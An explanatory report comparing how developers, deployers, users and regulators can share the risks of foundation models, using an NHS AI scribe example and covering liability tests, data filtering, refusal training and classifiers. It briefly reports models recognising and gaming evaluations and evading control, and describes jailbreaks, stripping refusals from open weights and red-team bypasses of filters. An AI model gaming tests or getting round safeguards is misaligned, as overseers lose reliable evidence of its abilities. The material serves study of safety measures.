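# Who should reduce the risks of large pre-trained AI models, and how: developers, deployers and regulators compared

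## Large pre-trained models and the parties around them

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad range of data, which its developer or other companies can adapt to many tasks. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Training a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), so few companies do it and many others build on their models. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 onwards, and found links among about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, software firms and state agencies. The real network is larger, because these documents don't include private deals.

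Several of these organisations have usually contributed to a system that harms a member of the public, and more than one of them could have prevented the harm.

A hospital may buy an AI scribe, which records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. The vendor did not train the language model that writes the note, but pays a large AI company to use it. If the note names the wrong drug and nobody notices, the next doctor may prescribe from it. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found such errors. Twenty-seven scribes were in use at the time, none of them under medical-device rules.

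### The parties

| Party | What it does | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains a foundation model and decides how to release it | The AI company whose model drafts the note |
| Downstream developer | Modifies another party's foundation model, by further training or by building tools around it | The scribe vendor |
| Deployer | Puts an AI system to use in its own work or offers it to its own customers | The hospital, and also the vendor, which offers the scribe to hospitals |
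| User | Operates the system and acts on its output | The doctor |
| Regulator | Sets, checks or enforces rules on AI with legal power | The medical-device regulator, among others |

These are working definitions, and the legal ones differ in detail. The table has no row for patients, who bear the harm but hold almost none of the controls beyond the chance to object to the recording.

Downstream developers are the most varied group. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines them as anyone who modifies another actor's foundation model, from an individual to a large corporation, and excludes those who use a model unchanged. Under this definition, a hospital that uses an AI scribe as supplied is a deployer. If its own programmers connect the underlying model to the pharmacy system, the hospital is also a downstream developer.

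Other parties rarely deal with the patient's case directly but have some control over it. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out the computers on which developers train and run their models. The hospital can also use its own equipment instead. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the host, which provides computing equipment, from the user of that equipment, and describes an organisation that is both because it keeps a self-contained AI machine on its own premises. Model hosting services such as Hugging Face store models for others to download, and some also run them for customers. Independent evaluators, including the non-profit research group METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models that they neither build nor sell.

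One company can hold many of these positions. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that Google rents out computing through Google Cloud, supplies training data through YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and deploys them in its Gemini products. They advise lawmakers to attach rules to the role a company plays in the path to a harm, regardless of which company performs it. A rule for "AI companies" would treat Google's cloud business and its chatbot alike, although the staff of each can see and stop quite different things.

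### From training data to a patient's record

Developers and the data workers they hire start by gathering enormous numbers of examples from across the internet, removing duplicates, and filtering out some harmful or private material. The developer has nearly all the control at this stage, because the model will not learn from material the developer leaves out. Bengio and colleagues describe public information about training data as limited and inconsistent. A scribe vendor, for example, may have no way to find out how much British clinical language went into the model it is paying for.

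In pre-training, the developer runs this data through a network of artificial "neurons" and adjusts the strength of the connections between them. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If the developer rents the chips from a cloud company, that company already measures chip-hours and energy for billing and can cut the developer off at once, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. But it knows little about what runs on its machines, and closer tracking could expose the developer's trade secrets.

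Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective dataset. Staff may train it on worked examples from one field, or reward the outputs that human reviewers prefer and penalise the rest. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help in obtaining chemical weapons. Developers alternate fine-tuning with testing until they are satisfied with the results. Outside evaluators may also test the model, though what they see depends largely on the access the developer grants. Neither group sees real use at this stage, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a clean test result can mislead both groups.

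GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. Safeguards, meaning any measures to prevent harmful outputs or actions, can therefore be built into a model's weights or into the software around them. An AI agent is a system in which a model uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages or running code. The model's developer may build the system itself or leave that to others. The developer also decides the terms of release, which determine how much control it will keep.

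The vendor of the hospital's scribe takes over here. It adds speech recognition, writes the standing instructions that tell the model how to lay out a note, and connects the result to patient records. It may also fine-tune the model. If it does this through the developer's own service, the developer supplies the base model and the computing, and the vendor supplies specialist data and expertise. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as co-creation. A vendor can also test a model against its own clinical standards. Abridge, one of the larger scribe companies, did this as a launch partner for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published a statement from an OpenAI executive crediting the model with a 25% gain in "clinical quality coverage". Both companies had something to sell, so the figure is weak evidence about safety. The episode does show a downstream company testing a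 model for a use it understands better than the developer does.

This handover divides both control and knowledge between the original developer and the downstream developer. Williams and colleagues observe that a downstream developer may not know enough about the underlying model to spot the risks of its own changes, while the original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make.

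In daily use, the hospital and its doctors play a leading role in reducing risk. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the supplier should provide a clinical safety case, and the hospital should appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, train staff, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The doctor reviews and approves each output before anyone acts on it. Only the people in the consulting room know what was said there, so they can notice errors that no laboratory can. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) used this knowledge by studying comments that users of a scribe submitted in a large US hospital system, and found signs of errors serious enough to affect patient safety.

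Finding individual errors is easier than measuring how common they are. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, covers 565 notes from the same 142 consultations. The auditors had two AI models try to refute each suspected error, and 618 remained. When they changed only the instruction to the reviewing model, the share of suspected errors it confirmed went from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that asks its vendor for an error rate should therefore also ask who did the checking and how strictly.

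Regulators see the least of how a product is used day to day unless someone reports to them, and their powers depend on how the law classes the product. In England, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices, while the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals. In July 2026 the MHRA confirmed that some tools intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as medical devices, but tools intended to support diagnosis or treatment are. Hospitals remain responsible for safe deployment in either case, according to the letter announcing this, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete.

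### Three ways of reaching a model

How much a recipient can change depends on the form in which the model arrives.

The hospital gets a finished product, which it cannot retrain. It can choose settings and note templates, decide which departments use the scribe, and switch it off. It still has more control over what the product does than a buyer of ordinary software, because doctors can often give a scribe instructions in plain language. NHS England warns that such instructions can push a product beyond its intended purpose, for instance by having it suggest diagnoses, and expects suppliers to build in limits to prevent this.

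The vendor in the example uses the model through a paid API (application programming interface). Its software sends the transcript to servers that the developer runs or controls, which return a draft note. The vendor can write instructions, add filters, connect the model to other tools and, where the developer offers it, fine-tune the model, but it cannot access the weights. The developer can monitor traffic and suspend customers who break the rules, though Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* cautions that customers can still get past safeguards through clever prompts or fine-tuning. The developer can also update the model, and the scribe may then behave differently even though neither the vendor nor the hospital has changed it. NHS England therefore tells hospital boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage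 changes, including when a supplier updates its AI model. It also lists the lack of control over data handling among the risks of externally hosted models.

The third form is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A vendor using one can keep patient data on its own or the hospital's machines, retrain the model as deeply as its skill and budget allow, and remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. The developer sees none of this. It can publish guidance and set licence terms, but it is hard to enforce a licence against someone running a private copy, and once the weights are public the developer cannot shut down the systems that others have built on them. Partnership on AI therefore suggests that developers might release models in stages, offering access through an interface first and publishing the weights only after a period of observation.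 The order matters because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

A hosting service that runs a model for its customers can monitor how they use it, much as the developer of a closed model can. If the service only offers the model for download, it can do little more than remove the listing and respond to complaints.

Vendors can move along this scale. Abridge's software runs in more than 300 health systems, and according to Healthcare Innovation's *Abridge Seeks to Connect Care Delivery, Payment, Research*, the company is now training a healthcare model with the chip maker Nvidia, one of its investors. mHealthSpot's *Abridge launches a patient-centered AI platform* adds that the new model builds on Nvidia's open Nemotron family and on de-identified clinical data. So a firm that tested OpenAI's model as a customer is taking on much of a developer's work and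 gaining control over training, though hospitals might see no difference in the products they use.

### Who can, who ought to, and who pays

Arguments about AI harm often fail to distinguish who can reduce a risk, who should reduce it, and who bears the consequences if nobody does.

Several parties could reduce the risk of a wrong drug name. The developer could improve how the model handles drug names for all its customers at once. The vendor could make the scribe flag any drug in the note that does not appear in the transcript, the hospital could compare a sample of notes with recordings, and the doctor could read more slowly. Curl and Rozenshtein consider a similar case in which a person relies on false medical advice from an AI system. They conclude that reasonable people will disagree about which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost (the "least-cost avoider" in legal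 terms). Some risks are less open to dispute. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, where repairing the model once is more reliable than adding a separate safeguard to every product built on it.

The party that can prevent a harm is not necessarily the one that should have to. A doctor can catch every error in a note, but the hospital bought the scribe to save the doctor's time, and NHS England lists over-reliance on the output as a hazard. Whether it is fair to make the patient's safety depend on the doctor's final check is a moral question that measurements of cost cannot answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues against placing the whole burden on any one party, because that party would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. The American Medical Association reached a similar position in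 a brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. But when the duty is divided, each party may assume that another is doing the checking.

Liability can also fall on the hospital using the model. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot hand over to a supplier. NHS England warns that liability may default to the trust if nobody can establish which party is liable, or if the supplier has too little insurance or does not accept full responsibility. Few cases have been decided, and the law is largely unsettled. But the trust's liability follows from its relationship with the patient, whether or not it was best placed to prevent the error. A trust could therefore have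 to compensate a patient for a flaw in model weights that its staff have never seen and cannot change. It could still sue the vendor, but whether the vendor could then recover anything from the model's developer would depend on the terms between those two companies.

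## How to judge which party is best placed to reduce a risk

Lawyers, economists and standards bodies use several tests to decide who should reduce a risk. They ask who can prevent the harm most cheaply, who knows enough to notice it, who controls the part of the system that fails, who contributed most to the harm, and whether anyone could enforce a duty on that party. Who pays for the harm is a separate question, because a hospital may have to pay for an error it could not have prevented. The tests often identify different parties. When an AI scribe writes down the wrong drug, the doctor is best able to notice the error, having heard the consultation. But the developer controls the model that wrote the note, and a regulator would find it easier to inspect one developer than every consulting room in the country.

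### The lowest cost of prevention

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The idea comes from tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm that others cause them. If the least-cost avoider has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

It can be hard to tell which party is best placed to reduce a risk. In the case of false medical advice that Curl and Rozenshtein discuss, four parties could have prevented the harm. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medical claims, the deployer could have added safeguards or warnings, the platform that distributed the advice could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked it elsewhere. The downsides of these measures are hard to compare. A more cautious model may also refuse medical questions it would have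 answered correctly, while a warning takes the deployer almost no effort to add, but users may ignore it. The law professors Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, whom Curl and Rozenshtein cite, concluded that neither the developer nor the hospital is clearly the cheapest avoider when medical AI causes harm.

Curl and Rozenshtein still treat the principle as a useful starting point. For unintended failures, such as invented facts, they look to developers and deployers, who can build protections around the model. For deliberate misuse, they look to the user, who chose to do it.

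In The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a brokerage using a general model can probably prevent a breach of financial law more cheaply than the model's developer can, because it already has a compliance team. He thinks even a private investor can do so more cheaply, because legal advice about one known activity costs less than a programme to guard against every possible breach by every user. Solowey gives no figures, but his reasoning is persuasive where the harm depends on rules specific to the user's business. It is less persuasive when thousands of users face the same fault, since each would have to pay separately to deal with it.

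He also concedes that naming one liable party in advance would make disputes cheaper to settle, but he expects worse incentives to outweigh the saving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about naming only one party. It draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, which found that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. At present, for instance, the person who approves the last step of an AI agent's work may be liable for an error, while the designer of the memory component that caused it is not.

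### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 companies deploy the same model, and each loses $20,000 a year to the model's errors, or $20 million in total. The developer can spend $2 million a year to halve these errors for every company. Each deployer can spend $10,000 a year on its own checks, which remove 80% of the errors that reach it.

| Who acts | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net saving |
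|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | $2 million | $10 million | $8 million |
| All the deployers, without the developer | $10 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| The developer and all the deployers | $12 million | $18 million | $6 million |

The developer is the least-cost avoider, although the deployers' checks would prevent more harm. Once the developer has acted, each deployer still faces $10,000 in losses. Checks would cost each deployer $10,000 and prevent only $8,000 of those losses, so they are no longer worth the money.

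Deployers' own checks are worthwhile where the stakes are high. Suppose a deployer would lose $500,000 a year. The developer's fix reduces this to $250,000, and the deployer's checks remove a further $200,000 for the same $10,000. With these costs, checks are worthwhile for any deployer that would lose more than $25,000 a year without the developer's fix. Requiring the same thing of all deployers would therefore be wasteful for most of them or dangerous for a few.

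The number of deployers matters too, because the developer's cost stays the same however many customers benefit. With 500 ordinary deployers, the developer acting alone and the deployers acting alone would each save $3 million. With fewer, the deployers are the better choice.

Being the cheapest avoider does not give the developer a reason to act. The deployers bear the losses here, so the developer would gain nothing by spending $2 million unless the law made it responsible or the deployers paid for the improvement. They might well pay, because the developer needs only $2,000 from each of them to cover its costs, and a deployer would prefer the fix to running its own checks at any price below $4,000. If the losses fell on patients instead, neither company would have this incentive. Each might also hold back in the hope that the other will act, the kind of interaction described by game-theoretic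 models of regulation.

Real decisions are harder mainly because nobody has reliable numbers for the table. In the audit of AI scribes, a new instruction to the reviewing model raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that uncertain about its error rate cannot be confident whether its losses are above or below $25,000.

### Information and control

When the costs are unknown, it is often easier to find out who understands a problem and who can change its cause.

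*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that users know best how they will use a system, and so what is at risk if it fails, but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier in the supply chain. For example, a hospital knows which of its wards prescribe the most dangerous drugs, while the developer may know that its model confuses rare drug names. Someone has to put the two facts together to see how serious the risk is. Information is easy to hand over, unlike control over a model's weights. If a hospital lacks a warning that the developer could have given, the better remedy may be to require the developer to provide one.

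For technical control, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did. Whoever controls a layer could then be liable for failures in it. This would work well when a failure occurs in a single layer, but a failure could also involve several layers, each controlled by a different company. For example, a wrong drug name might appear in a note because the speech recognition missed a word, the language model filled the gap incorrectly and the note template had no place to mark doubt.

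A duty to reduce a risk achieves little when the party that holds it has no control over that risk. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, software providers have in some settings shifted risk management to their end users, which can undermine it because those users may lack the necessary control. A contract that made a hospital responsible for the accuracy of a model it cannot retrain would have the same flaw.

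*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. Its rule for dividing up the work is that an organisation should take on a task if it has, or could develop, enough information or capability to do something useful about the risk, or if it has substantially more of either than others in the chain.

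Under this rule, the developer should do any testing that needs direct access to the model or its training data, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. It should also identify foreseeable misuse, take precautions against it, and give others the information they need. Downstream developers and deployers should work out the risks of their particular use, ask the developer for any missing information, and report serious faults and incidents to it. A company that substantially fine-tunes a model should consider taking on the developer's tasks as well, since the new version may be able to do things the original could not.

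It is sensible to include capability that a company could develop, because otherwise a firm could avoid a task by never hiring anyone able to do it. But the rule doesn't specify which party should act when two qualify. If the developer and the deployer can both act on the same error, both are responsible for it. This guards against gaps in responsibility, but it can also lead to everybody acting, as in the worked example, where the net saving is then $2 million lower than if the developer had acted alone.

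### Contribution to the harm

A court deciding who should pay compensation often looks at what each party did. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that if a company reaches a model through an API and strips out its safeguards, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise. Where the shares are hard to prove, the paper suggests following US law on cleaning up polluted sites, with each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that Colorado adopted a law in 2026 that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

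How much a party contributed to a harm is a better guide to how much it is to blame than to how well it could prevent the harm. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages has contributed more to the harm than anyone else, but may be anonymous and in another country. The victim's email provider has done nothing wrong, but it can block thousands of the messages.

### Whether anyone could enforce the duty

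Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that lawmakers ask whether an outsider can tell if a company is complying, whether an agency has the legal power, expertise and money to act, and whether the penalty is enough to deter. A regulator can fairly easily check that a developer submitted a model for review before release. Checking that the company's internal safety work matches its public promises is much harder and may require audits or whistleblowers. Research on crime suggests that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. Curl and Rozenshtein infer that governments may gain more from monitoring AI companies better than from increasing fines.

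This test tends to favour duties on developers because there are few of them. In the worked example, a regulator could check one developer or 1,000 deployers. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about downstream developers, who are so numerous, varied and fast-growing in number that regulating them directly could be impractical and stifle innovation. They expect the law will need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They would consider direct rules for downstream developers who can still raise a risk to an unacceptable level.

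This shortcut has limits. A developer can restrict changes to a model only while it controls access, and it loses that control once the weights are public. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that where new companies can easily enter a market, rules that bind only established companies may send customers to less scrupulous suppliers.

### How much context a harm requires

Some harms, such as sexual images of children, are recognisable without knowing anything about the user. A developer can remove such images from the training data and train the model to refuse requests for them without blocking any customer's legitimate use. Doing so protects every product built on the model.

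Other harms depend on what somebody does with the output. An invented quotation from a politician may be satire on one website and disinformation on another. The developer sees the request for the quotation but not where it will appear, so it can only allow both uses or block both. The deployer, or the platform that carries the text, is more likely to know how it is being used. Deployers and platforms can therefore act more precisely, but they have to monitor individual uses, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that they may lack the resources or the incentive to do this well.

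The "upstream" measures they recommend for harms that need no context are aimed at chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers, and they place model developers further downstream. The same reasoning applies between the developer and the user, because the earlier a party acts, the more uses it affects and the less it knows about each one.

False medical advice falls between the two extremes. If a model generates the claim that two drugs are safe together when they are not, the claim is wrong in every setting, and the developer can test for it and correct it once. But a standard dose may be right for most adults and dangerous for someone with failing kidneys. The model can take the kidney failure into account only if the deployer connects the model to the patient's record or the user mentions the condition. The deployer also decides whether its product should answer medical questions at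 all. The four parties in the example are therefore partly preventing different errors, which is one reason it is hard to name a single cheapest avoider.

Almost all harms depend on context to some degree. Detailed knowledge of viruses can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, so a developer that removes it from a model loses both uses. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse, even though preventive rules risk being too broad. This is a reason to accept some overly broad restrictions by developers to prevent weapons, but far fewer to prevent misleading adverts.

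### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries who should deal with 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, participants rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The actors were developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users, and other people whom AI affects.

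Developers of foundation models received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) received the same ratings on most of them. Affected people received 2 or 3 on most risks, although the panel considered them and users the most vulnerable. One participant wrote that affected people lack the "agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks. The experts agreed most about who had primary responsibility and least about who had moderate responsibility.

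These ratings are difficult to use for assigning tasks because each combines judgements about how far an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these judgements. A regulator could receive a 5 because it has a duty to protect the public, even though it cannot alter a model, and a developer could receive a 5 because it can alter the model. The survey also did not cover which measures work or what they cost, so it cannot identify the least-cost avoider.

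The panel was also not a random sample. The researchers invited some participants, colleagues nominated others, and some put themselves forward. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people approached through the two channels the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and only 214 participants finished all three rounds. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The results are still good evidence that many specialists expect developers and governments to take the lead. Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve.

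### Whether safety belongs to the model or to its use

Saeri and colleagues give their own argument for the panel's emphasis on developers. The same model can aid cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard in the model or the system around it may reduce many risks at once. For the most severe harms, they think deployers and users would act too late or on too small a scale.

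The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued for a very different emphasis in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, where a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or file, which the model writing the email is not given. A developer could reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails, including legitimate marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

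Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They make exceptions for material that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, and say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse. They exclude cases where people rely on flawed medical advice, and agree that studying models makes sense there, so the scribe's wrong drug name is not a counterexample. They also want companies that host models to monitor for misuse and report it, partly on least-cost grounds, because it is easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than each request as it arrives.

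The phishing argument is strongest for a chatbot that writes one message. When an AI agent writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords, the malicious part is included in its task, and its developer can train it to stop. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several models so that no single model is given the whole plan.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. That is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of it by allowing exceptions. The remaining dispute is over how many serious risks a developer can recognise without knowing how the model will be used.

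Which party is best placed depends partly on which risks people have in mind. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two traditions. Safety engineers usually assess a system in the setting where it will operate, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. People who work on the safety of the most advanced models typically study dangers that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. The phishing argument does not apply to that danger, which does not depend on a user hiding a purpose from the model.

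Carey (2025) makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act in *Regulating Uncertainty*. The Act places extra duties on the developers of systemic-risk models, which are those capable enough to cause widespread harm. Carey objects that the harm occurs through the finished systems built on these models, and that such systems carry only some transparency duties unless they count as high-risk. A company could put a very powerful model into a product that the law treats as minimal risk, and few of the safety duties would apply to that product. Carey calls this a regulatory "blind spot". He holds that any system containing a systemic-risk model takes on its risk, so he does not share the view that safety lies mostly outside the model.

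*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks across development, release and use. But a developer may know little about how a particular deployer uses its model.

The alternative is to give more duties to the companies that build on these models, but Carey warns that this could overburden small firms and split risk management among too many parties. The worked example suggests limiting the extra duties to deployers with a lot at stake. EU law already does something like this through its list of high-risk uses, but the list is based on a system's purpose. A general chatbot with millions of users may therefore not be listed, even if its small error rate adds up to more harm than a faulty tool in one hospital.

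## What the model's developer can do

The developer can reduce a model's risks before anyone else can. It chooses the training data, trains and tests the model, screens customers' requests, decides who may use the model, and repairs or withdraws it if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control after release, so the safety of an open-weight model depends heavily on data selection, training and testing.

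### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Before training a model, the developer can use software to find and remove documents on dangerous subjects. By 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered their training data, but none had published exactly what they removed or how they checked the result.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published a test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers listed terms common in papers on biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A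 milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small language model, which classified each one as about dangerous biology or not. It classified almost half of them as not, which suggests that a word list alone removes a lot of harmless text. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to rate each possible answer separately. On general knowledge, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers also found it hard to teach them the missing knowledge, even with 10,000 rounds of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within a few hundred rounds of such training.

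The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, but so could a person with the same tool, so the model adds less in that case. The models tested were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the harmless material that remains.

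Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training data of its new open-weight model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the increase between the two models.

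One likely reason for this modest effect is that the new model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Anything K3 had learned about hacking was therefore already in the weights when the new training began. Moonshot also used that training to make the model much better at programming, and a model that can repair complicated software has many of the skills needed to attack it. The new model scored 65.7% on a test of realistic coding tasks, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

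### Training the model to refuse or answer safely

The developer can fine-tune the model on examples of harmful requests so that it responds with a refusal or a safe answer. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the model can name the combinations to avoid without explaining how to produce more toxic gas. The behaviour is part of the model's weights, so it is present in every product that uses the model, and the model costs almost no more to run.

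Refusal training leaves most of the dangerous knowledge in the model. A user may still reach it with a jailbreak, a request worded to get past the model's safeguards, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Too much refusal training also makes a model refuse harmless questions.

Some models also refuse much less often than others. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks or trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). In these tests, K3's limited skill held it back more than its safeguards did. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

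Refusals do not necessarily improve as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at about the same rate as three earlier models. It did become better at ignoring harmful instructions hidden in the material it reads, such as web pages.

A more drastic kind of training scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, and found that it made up for the main weakness of filtering, because the model could no longer make good use of a dangerous passage in its prompt. But further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while it did not affect the filtered models. The two methods worked best together, but even the combination failed against an attacker who both retrained the model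 and supplied the missing text.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Developers test a model before release to find out what malicious users could do with it and how well its safeguards would stop them. These questions need different tests. Anthropic switched off the cybersecurity safeguards to measure Mythos 5.1's hacking ability, but left them on when its own staff and outside firms tried to get past them. To assess the risk from biological weapons, it used specialists who tried to draw out dangerous answers, automated question sets, and a tabletop exercise in which biologists with PhDs worked with AI experts.

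Tests reduce risk only if the developer acts on the results. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to set limits on acceptable risk and check against them whenever they decide whether to continue with a model. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable in biology than Mythos 5 but still short of the next risk tier in its own policy, so it kept its existing safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

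A test can also measure the wrong thing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on a widely used four-option test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where random guessing gives 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. A developer that skipped this step might overestimate its model's knowledge, or conclude that a safeguard had failed when it had worked.

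Failing to detect a dangerous ability is the more serious mistake. Some models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, as Bengio and colleagues note, so such an ability may go unnoticed until after release. Anthropic acknowledges that its own behaviour tests give it less insight into very long tasks and settings where several AI agents work together. It would also like to run more tests with impossible tasks, which tend to bring out bad behaviour. These gaps are serious because customers use the newest models for long tasks and teams of agents.

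### Filters on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads the conversation between a user and a model and stops it if it looks harmful. It works separately from the model's own refusals, so an attacker has to get past both. However, it uses computing power on every request and will sometimes block a legitimate one.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary users, they raised the share of conversations with a refusal by 0.38 percentage points.

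*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of such filters designed to use less compute and be harder to fool. The new filters read each reply together with the request that led to it, rather than checking the two separately. A "probe" that takes very little compute first looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

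The team paid people to attack each design, a practice called red-teaming. They counted a bypass as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate filters for requests and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
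| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

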